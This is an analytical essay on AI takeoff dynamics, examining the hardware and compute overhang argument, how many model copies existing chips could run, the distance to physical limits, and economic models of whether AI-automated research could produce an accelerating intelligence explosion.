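The most serious objection to the overhang argument is that any AI able to make good use of idle hardware will be preceded by a slightly worse AI that can use the same hardware a little less well. The hardware will therefore already be in use when the better AI arrives.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a new audio player, which a company can copy to millions of computers at almost no cost. The world's supply of music playback doesn't jump, because those computers already have a slightly worse player. AI Impacts concludes that easy copying may amplify a discontinuity but could hardly create one. It agrees that human-level software produced when the page was written, around 2018, would have spread quickly and caused a discontinuity, but says that the software itself would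 already have been one.

The objection also applies to content. In the reading group, one participant asked why an AI that could read very fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet, since it would presumably have done so while it was still a worse AI learning to read. Language models have since developed in roughly this way, as developers trained them on much of the internet's text while they were well below human level. Bostrom's fast reader with an unread library is therefore no longer a good picture of how AI develops.

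One hardware overhang reappears with every new model. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computer that trained it can then run a great many copies. But as AI Impacts points out, the new copies mostly replace somewhat worse software doing similar work, so the gain is only the difference between the two models.

The objection depends on the slightly worse AI being almost as useful as the better one, and on someone deploying it widely, which competition between developers makes more likely. It might also seem to depend on the worse AI having enough time to use up the overhang before the better one arrives, since most of the hardware could still be idle if the gap were only a month.

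A short interval doesn't help much to produce a jump. If uptake takes a weekend, the first AI fills the idle hardware long before the better one arrives a month later. If uptake takes ten months, the hardware is still mostly idle when the better AI arrives, but that AI also needs about ten months to fill it. A jump would require the better AI to spread much faster than its predecessor, for instance because it was the first that could earn or steal the money for its own hardware. One participant in the reading group thought this would matter only for a tiny project, since a well-funded one could buy the hardware anyway.

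### The missing insight

Defenders of the overhang argument can reply that there may be no slightly worse AI. If human-level AI depends on one missing insight, then no program can use the idle hardware until that insight is found, after which programs can use all of the hardware. Bostrom suggests that a breakthrough of this kind could take AI from below human level to far above it with no stages in between. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls the last pieces of such a project "missing gears". Its example is whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. Researchers who had done 99 percent of the work would presumably have much less than 99 percent of a working mind.

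This reply could well be correct, but it changes what explains the jump. In the bottleneck example, software went from 1 to 1,000 because of a discovery, and compute only capped output at 100. As one member of the reading group put it, the discontinuity in ability now needs its own explanation, which the overhang can't provide.

The reply works only if the insight comes after the hardware is in place, since otherwise there is no hardware overhang to release. The insight also has to be all or nothing, so that half of the idea isn't already worth using, and running worse software on more chips must not give similar results. Finally, the first program to use the insight has to be reasonably efficient. If the world's spare hardware could run a thousand copies of a well-written program, but the first version wastes 99.9 percent of its computing power, all that hardware can run only one copy. AI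 Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes this opposite case, in which the first powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare. Further growth would then depend on how quickly programmers could remove the waste.

The number of insights still missing also matters. If ability improves a thousandfold in equal proportional steps, a single step multiplies it by 1,000, three steps multiply it by 10 each, and thirty steps raise it by about 26 percent each. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* tentatively counts three major paradigms in the history of AI (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. If about thirty more smaller breakthroughs lie ahead, the last is unlikely to make a huge difference, unless it is a missing gear that makes the others work. The post has no settled definition of a breakthrough, so its count is a rough guide at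 best.

AI Impacts is sceptical that AI depends on one such idea. People have invented many simple things, but a single advance rarely delivers more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace. AI Impacts had verified only about five that did. It also doubts that thresholds usually produce jumps in value. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, so the first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, and buyers would see no great jump in value for money. But manufacturers can plan that spending only because they know which speed to aim for. If AI depends on an insight that nobody has had, developers don't know what to spend money on.

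## Which resources AI leaves unused, and how large the gaps are

People use "compute overhang" for several different gaps. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a post on LessWrong, recommends avoiding the term or defining it on every use, because researchers disagree about what it means and so did the friends whom the author asked. The post and the comments under it contain five meanings that matter for takeoff:

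- Enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This was the friends' most common answer.
- Developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. The post proposes this as the standard definition.
- One or a few easy insights would let developers build human-level AI with far less compute than the largest training runs so far.
- Running an AI takes much less compute than training it, so whoever has trained one can run many copies.
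- Once human-level AI exists, better software could get much more intelligence out of the amount of compute that trained it.

The friends' answer is the least useful. With good enough methods, human-level AI would need only a little hardware, so the hardware may well have existed for years, but that makes no difference until somebody finds the methods.

Each of the other gaps can exist without the rest. If every AI chip in the world were training one model, nobody could quickly enlarge the training run. But the chips could still run many copies of the model afterwards, and better software could still make its successor far more capable.

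The difference matters for a well-known argument for advancing AI as fast as possible, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used in 2023. The argument is that if the smartest AIs always need most of the world's computing hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly let thousands of fast AIs run on idle chips. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, replies that such an AI might still discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter and faster AIs run soon afterwards. The gap in software would therefore remain even if every chip were in use.

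### Chips

Few AI chips sit idle. Demand for them still exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. But frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It puts the total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the common unit.

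Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in October 2025. The whole industry had 20 million in May 2026, which leaves OpenAI room to grow about 18-fold, or somewhat less after counting the chips it bought in between. OpenAI could grow that much only by outbidding every other user of AI chips, so the industry as a whole doesn't have the same room to grow.

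A company can also move its chips between uses. OpenAI used about 44 percent of its chips to run models and the rest for training and experiments. If it had stopped serving users, it could have increased compute for training and experiments by about 80 percent, but would have lost most of its income.

Another obstacle is that the world's AI chips are spread out. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent per site. To use most of the world's chips for one training run, a developer would have to link a great many sites.

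The leading AI companies are narrowing this gap by buying more compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the total computing capacity of AI chips grew only 2.6-fold in a year. A company can grow faster than the total only while there is capacity it doesn't already use. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may raise their shares rapidly over the next few years, but that continued scaling would then require "an economic transformation".

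Chip production sets a similar limit. In the middle of the decade, AI used roughly a fifth of the output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. If AI's demand tripled every year and TSMC's output stayed level, AI would use all of it after about a year and a half. After that, AI computing could grow only as fast as companies built factories and improved the chips.

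Electricity supply also limits how quickly a company can expand a site. According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes almost three years.

Even a busy chip can leave most of its arithmetic capacity unused. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumes that chips running a model reach 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed, so perfect use would yield 3 to 20 times as much computation. Memory is a large part of the reason. For each step of writing, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the record of the text so far, and in long tasks this usually takes longer than the calculating.

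Newer hardware is narrowing this gap. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity, the capacity to run models, accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of that gain comes from buying different chips, so owners of older ones can't get all of it through better software.

### Copies of a trained model

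The computer that trains a model can later run many copies of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of text, and running the model takes about two. A computer that spends three months training a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore process 45 trillion with the finished model in the next three months. That is about 5.8 million tokens a second, enough for some 430,000 copies that each write ten words a second. The real number would be lower, because memory slows down writing more than it slows down training.

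Eth and Davidson (2025) give a similar figure in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They think the computing power used to train a frontier model at the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number will reach many millions within a few years.

The number of copies rises with training compute because developers usually increase a model's size and its training text together. A run with 1,000 times the compute therefore uses about 32 times as much text. If that run also takes three months, the computer used for it can run about 32 times as many copies, or some 14 million. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when it was written.

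To compare copies with human workers, we need to know how much work a copy does. A copy that writes ten words a second around the clock produces almost five times as many words as a person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day. But words are a poor measure of work, and estimates that use different measures disagree widely.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person's thinking amounts to about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5 would be equivalent to 80 million workers. Epoch AI based a second estimate on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about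 300 million. These figures apply only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

An older method divides the available compute by an estimate of what a human brain performs, about 10¹⁵ operations a second. It gives about 100,000 workers for the same chips. Epoch AI calls this "around 500×" smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only about 70.

GovAI applied the token method to AI research. OpenAI's compute for running models can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The result depends heavily on how many tokens a day's research takes. If it took 30 million, the same compute would be enough for about 330,000 researchers.

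Frontier companies now employ only thousands of researchers. GovAI describes this workforce growing to "at least millions", roughly a thousandfold increase, once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs. Across the whole field, Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of research on AI software, so a few million AI systems doing research would be closer to a tenfold increase. Most of those people, however, don't work on the most advanced systems.

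The first AI able to do all of this research may also be very expensive to run. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. According to Epoch AI, the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. If that continued, a thousandfold handicap would disappear in about 2.7 years.

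The workforce is also unlikely to grow a thousandfold in a single step, because AI takes over some research tasks before others. If AI can do 95 percent of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 5 percent, which then get 20 times as much human effort as before, as Eth and Davidson point out. In August 2026, AI systems at Anthropic already completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, according to figures that GovAI cites. By the time AI can do the last task, a great many copies will already be doing research.

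The chips also have other uses. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the assumption that a company would train an AI researcher on a large computer and then run millions of copies on it. The company would need some of the same chips to test the researchers' ideas and train the next model. GovAI's 20 million AI researchers would take up all the compute that OpenAI now uses to run models for its customers.

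Even so, the increase would be extraordinarily fast by the standards of human research. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow 100-fold. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* notes that the difficulty of dividing and coordinating the work may limit what millions of additional researchers can achieve.

### Software efficiency and the physical limits

Software efficiency measures how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Eth and Davidson's best-supported estimate is that efficiency in training language models doubles about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training. A less formal estimate is that the amount of text a dollar buys, at equal performance, doubles every 3.6 months, but this also reflects cheaper hardware and lower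 profit margins. Eth and Davidson choose a value between the two, about 6 months, or fourfold a year. GovAI uses a newer figure of 4.5 months for training, which is a little over sixfold a year.

Other kinds of software have improved at very different rates. The compute needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while the compute needed to train systems to play the video game Dota halved every 25 days over a shorter period. Among algorithms of all kinds, close to half barely improved on large datasets over several decades.

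Some of the progress that these estimates credit to software may come from larger computers. GovAI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves a lot of compute in large training runs but much less in small ones. If compute had stopped growing, such a design would have looked much less impressive.

The remaining improvement is far harder to estimate. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* puts it at about 12 orders of magnitude in the body and about 13 in the summary. The paper assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person uses about 10²⁴ operations to grow up and learn a profession. The AI would therefore have to improve by 5 orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person.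 The paper adds about 7 more for improvements beyond the human brain, with very wide uncertainty.

All three parts of this estimate are open to question. If the first such AI needed only 10²⁷ operations, the total would fall from 12 orders of magnitude to 10. This is why a commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that the sooner human-level AI arrives, the smaller this kind of overhang will be. The figure for human learning leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual started to learn. No existing system shows that the 7 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are possible, yet they make up more than half of the total.

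If Anyone Builds It argues for a large software gap by comparing a modern data centre, which needs as much electricity as a small city, with a person, who runs on about 100 watts. But a data centre runs many copies of a model at once. Epoch AI attributes 480,000 H100s to running OpenAI's models. If each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the total is about 670 megawatts, or just under 100 watts for each of 7 million digital workers. On the tasks that these models can do, they may already use about as much power as a person, so most of the gap with the human brain seems to be in learning rather than in running.

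Forethought estimates that chip technology could also improve by about 2 orders of magnitude with the current approach to making chips, or by about 6 in total if chips approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit. Chip production could grow by another 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by 9 more if people captured all of the sun's output from space.

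These add up to about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, 12 from software and 11 from hardware. Forethought converts them into jumps the size of GPT-2 to GPT-3, with about 4 from software, 2 from chip technology and at least 2 from chip production. The conversion assumes that more compute will keep improving AI as much as it has recently, which nobody has tested near these scales.

These distances to physical limits are overhangs in a different sense from another company's chips. Somebody could rent the chips tomorrow, but nobody has written software that is a trillion times more efficient. Some of it may be one easy insight away, as one meaning of "compute overhang" suggests, and some may take decades to find.

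### Unused ability in existing models

An AI model may have abilities that its users have not yet learned to use. How well it performs can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and its task. For example, a model might win 60 percent of the games in a test with a plain harness, and 95 percent with one that also saves the model's notes from one move to the next.

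Anyone who had seen only the first result would underestimate the model's ability at these games by 35 points. The plain harness may still be better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats them alike. But the higher score matters more for estimating what a model could suddenly start to do, since other users could get the same improvement as soon as they had the better harness.

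A gain of this kind on one test might not carry over to other work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks its own staff do. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capabilities. Better harnesses might have helped, but a high score on one test is no evidence that a model has hidden ability in every job.

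Developers can improve a finished model through better prompts, access to tools or a small amount of additional training. According to Forethought, Epoch AI estimated that selected techniques of this kind improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute would. Eth and Davidson report that single innovations often give more than a fivefold gain on this measure in particular areas, and occasionally about a hundredfold. These estimates cover only gains that developers have already found, and nobody can measure the ability that remains unused in today's models until someone finds a way to use it.

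### The gaps in years of ordinary progress

A factor of 1,000 means little without a pace to compare it with. If a resource normally grows by a factor g each year, a gap of size G is worth

years = log G / log g

Eth and Davidson report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap equals 5 years of ordinary progress, or 4.3 years if growth is slightly faster, at fivefold a year.

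| Gap | Size | Ordinary growth per year | Worth in years | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of an existing model | 5 to 30-fold | 5-fold | 1 to 2.1 | Better prompts, tools, harnesses and small amounts of training |
| OpenAI's chips in 2025 compared with all AI chips in 2026 | 18-fold | 5-fold | 1.8 | Buying or renting chips from other users |
| Thousands of researchers compared with millions | 1,000-fold | 20-fold | 2.3 | Running copies on existing chips |
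| Largest training run compared with the projection for 2030 | 1,000-fold | 5-fold | 4.3 | More chips, data centres and power stations |
| Software compared with human learning | 10⁵ | 4-fold | 8.3 | Discoveries |
| Software compared with its estimated limit | 10¹² | 4-fold | 20 | Discoveries |
| Chip technology and production compared with their limits on Earth | 10¹¹ | 2.6-fold | 27 | New kinds of chip and many more factories |

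The number of years of growth a gap represents can depend more on the growth rate used for comparison than on the size of the gap. The table uses 20-fold annual growth for the research workforce because Forethought estimates that the cognitive work AI models can do is growing more than 20-fold a year. At 20-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about two years. The number of human researchers in the United States grew 100-fold in seventy years, and at that rate the same increase takes about 105 years. Predictions that automated research would bring two years' or a century's growth in the workforce may therefore describe the same event.

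A gap's size in years also doesn't show how soon it could close. Developers could test some improvements to an existing model within a day. They could probably load copies of a finished model onto chips they already control within days, if they were willing to stop the chips' current work. Renting other companies' chips could take anywhere from days to years, depending on contracts and prices.

Gaps in hardware take longer to close. According to Forethought, putting a new chip technology into production and making enough of the chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. A 1,000-fold larger training run needs the new chips, the new factories and the power to run the chips.

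Forethought estimates that the gap in software is larger than all the hardware gaps on Earth combined. Closing it requires no new factories. Training a new model takes about three months, and changing a finished one takes much less. If the estimate is roughly right, the rate at which researchers make discoveries is what mainly limits software progress, and millions of additional researchers might change that rate.

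## When AI that improves AI speeds up its own progress

Each discovery that makes AI software more efficient lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which make further discoveries. This feedback loop can speed up discovery repeatedly, whereas a one-time increase in the workforce speeds it up once. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so progress accelerates only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for that.

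### The growth exponent

The simplest model of the loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a measure of AI capability, k is a constant that sets the initial pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly current capability affects the speed of further improvement. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, however good the AI has become. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is between 0 and 1, growth speeds up over time but stays slower than exponential.

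If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the equation gives an infinite A.

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose A starts at 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | A after 2 years | A after 5 years | A after 7 years |
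|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 3.7 | 16 | 35 |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 4.5 | 180 | 140,000 |

At p = 1.2, the curve reaches its vertical asymptote after 7.7 years, but its first few years look ordinary. After two years the three curves have reached 3.7, 4 and 4.5, and few measures of AI are precise enough to tell them apart. Growth with a vertical asymptote can start slowly, and if the first doubling took a century, the asymptote would be 770 years away.

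The human population may have grown like this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. For most of that time, growth was far too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, long before any asymptote, and people who use the equation for AI don't expect A to become infinite either. They think the equation could fit well over a large range of capability and then fail. Growth also might not follow a power law. If the speed of improvement were proportional to A times its logarithm, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach an asymptote.

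### Deriving the exponent from the economics of ideas

Recent work derives p from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for research productivity. The exponents λ and β stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

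λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because some of them try the same ideas at the same time or get in one another's way. This is the square-root assumption mentioned earlier.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so at β = 1 it halves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up. They removed duplicated text from training data, and they corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Nobody can make either discovery again.

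If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above 0, percentage growth falls as A rises. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have kept up steady growth only by putting ever more effort into research.

AI changes L. Suppose AI systems can do all the research, and C is the compute available to run them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same compute runs twice as many researchers, so L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

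dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the original power law with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, p is 1.2. Swapping the two values gives p = 0.8.

In this model, the AI systems doing research become more numerous but never more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls it a model of an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. The model may give something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent.

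### Returns to research

λ and β are hard to measure separately, partly because A has no natural unit, but their ratio is easier to estimate. This ratio is r, the returns to research:

r = λ/β

It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Combining it with the formula for p gives

p − 1 = β(r − 1)

so r and p are above 1 in the same cases. They are still different numbers, and r alone doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.4 and p is 1.2. If λ is 0.35 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.4 but p is only 1.1. With a first doubling of one year, ten doublings then take 7.5 years instead of 5.8. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also uses the letter r for the exponent p, so it is worth checking which of the two a paper means.

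Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the number of papers required triples each time while the number of AIs only doubles. In this case, r is about 0.6 and p about 0.4. If each doubling instead takes 50 percent more papers than the last, r is about 1.7 and p about 1.4. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model goes to infinity after eight months.

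Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and software efficiency takes one month to double when AI first takes over all the research. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in the first ten months. At today's pace of about one doubling every six months, the same gain would take two and a half years.

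### Estimates of r

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson put most weight on Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, which uses the number of researchers in the field to represent effort. Its central value is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

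Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This range includes an allowance of up to a factor of two for improvements that multiply the gains from better training, such as better prompting or running a model faster, and perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities. Both kinds of improvement are real, but Eth and Davidson estimated the sizes of these allowances by judgement rather than measurement. The top of the range depends more on the allowances than on the computer vision data.

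They then reduce the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical estimates come from a period when researchers' computers were also improving rapidly. The final range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it, so it doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate on fixed hardware.

Later work has not settled the question either. Tadepalli estimates r from the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. This efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown a little under 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives r = 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models is 1.89.

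### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to run experiments to know their results, and experiments need compute. If millions of AI systems doing research shared the chips that now serve a few thousand people, most of them might spend their time waiting. The feedback loop would then fail even if r had been well above 1 in past measurements.

How much this matters depends on how far labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research depends equally on labour and compute, and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays the same. Research output rises about 270-fold if σ is 2 and 32-fold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it rises just under twofold, and even unlimited labour could not more than double output.

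In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions under which the loop keeps accelerating growth. If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work benefits from the loop, so r would have to be above 2 if labour and compute had equal shares. If σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too.

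Eth and Davidson give three replies to the objection. Better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If it improved enough for a laptop to train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. Finally, a lab with abundant AI labour could choose experiments better, find bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

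The first reply works only if experiments at the scale of older models remain informative. When software becomes ten times more efficient, a company can run ten times as many GPT-3-sized experiments, but it can also train a better frontier model on the same chips. As Whitfill and Wu point out, the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run doesn't change. The second reply has a similar limit. If a company learns to extrapolate from experiments a thousand times smaller, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but it gets that gain only once. To keep the loop going, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

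To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what companies did as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should respond by using much more compute per employee. The data are 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and two ways of reading them give opposite answers:

- If the input to research is raw compute, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily.
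- If the input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The answers differ because frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, even though a unit of compute became much cheaper.

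The second estimate rests on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI divided its compute between research and training in 2024, and they applied that one-to-three ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier-sized experiments in their data therefore never changes, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate uses raw compute as the input, but if that were the right input, allowing for the size of frontier models shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely.

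Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. Even allowing for different definitions, this is far from a ratio of one to three. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, cite that figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and call the evidence on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly vary the labour and compute they give research teams or, more easily, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company has published such results, so it is still unclear whether limited compute would stop the loop or only slow it.

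### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of r describe what would happen once AI could do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is strong enough today, when AI does only part of it. They look for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or compute. This requires the product of three effects to be above 1:

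- how much research effort improves software efficiency, which is r
- how much greater efficiency improves AI capabilities
- how much better capabilities increase research effort

For the first effect, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so r is 1. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third effect is the least certain. To reach the threshold, each additional point would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent, so that doubling software efficiency would roughly double research effort.

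The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9 percent. Anthropic's best model gained 16 points on the index after February 2025, and the company's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point. Doubling software efficiency would then increase research effort by a little under half. The three effects multiply to about 0.56, and the paper concludes that the loop is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

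That conclusion depends on r being close to 1. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, the product would be 1.06, just above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and people also do research tasks that AI speeds up much less. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. If the true gain was twofold, the product would be only 0.28, and r would have to be above 3.5 to reach the threshold. The conclusion is therefore probably right, because it would be wrong only if r were high and the self-reports were accurate, which is an unlikely combination.

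The 9 percent figure is also an average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't have data detailed enough to check this, but they expect each point gained by newer models to add more to research than a point gained by older ones did. So a loop that has been too weak on average since 2025 could still become strong enough soon.

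A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's compute to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress could accelerate much more in coding and mathematics than in the rest of the economy.

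### The case that the loop could become explosive

GovAI's paper by Chan and co-authors focuses more on what happens after full automation. It uses values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, taken from Ho and Whitfill's work on three areas of AI research. If r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The power law shows how much this depends on r. The table below assumes that no effort is duplicated (λ = 1) and that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, GovAI's figure for how fast training efficiency has recently improved.

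| r | p | Improvement in efficiency before growth is ten times faster | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 1.07 | 10¹⁵-fold | 7.4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1,000,000-fold | 2.9 years |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 3,200-fold | 1.7 years |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 130-fold | 1 year |

If the jump in the workforce at full automation made the first doubling faster, all of these times would shrink in proportion, but the required improvements would stay the same. At r = 1.07, software would have to improve by 15 orders of magnitude for growth to become ten times faster, and Forethought estimates that there is room for only about 12. Progress would accelerate the whole way, but too slowly to produce an intelligence explosion unless something else also sped it up.

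GovAI recognises several other obstacles. It interprets the evidence on compute to mean that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. In coding and mathematics, AI can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, but in biology it may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Long training runs could also slow the loop.

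Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. The models behind most estimates of r treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to meet two conditions instead of one. It has to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, because the same compute has to cover more tasks as more are automated. The share of tasks that only humans can do also has to shrink quickly enough, or the people doing them will hold up everything else.

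Full automation isn't necessary in this model, provided the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli's central estimate for that condition is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for the second condition, on efficiency, is the r of 1.07. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations. That figure reflects input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how quickly efficiency is improving. Both conditions hold in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so a shortage of it could stop the loop even where both conditions hold.

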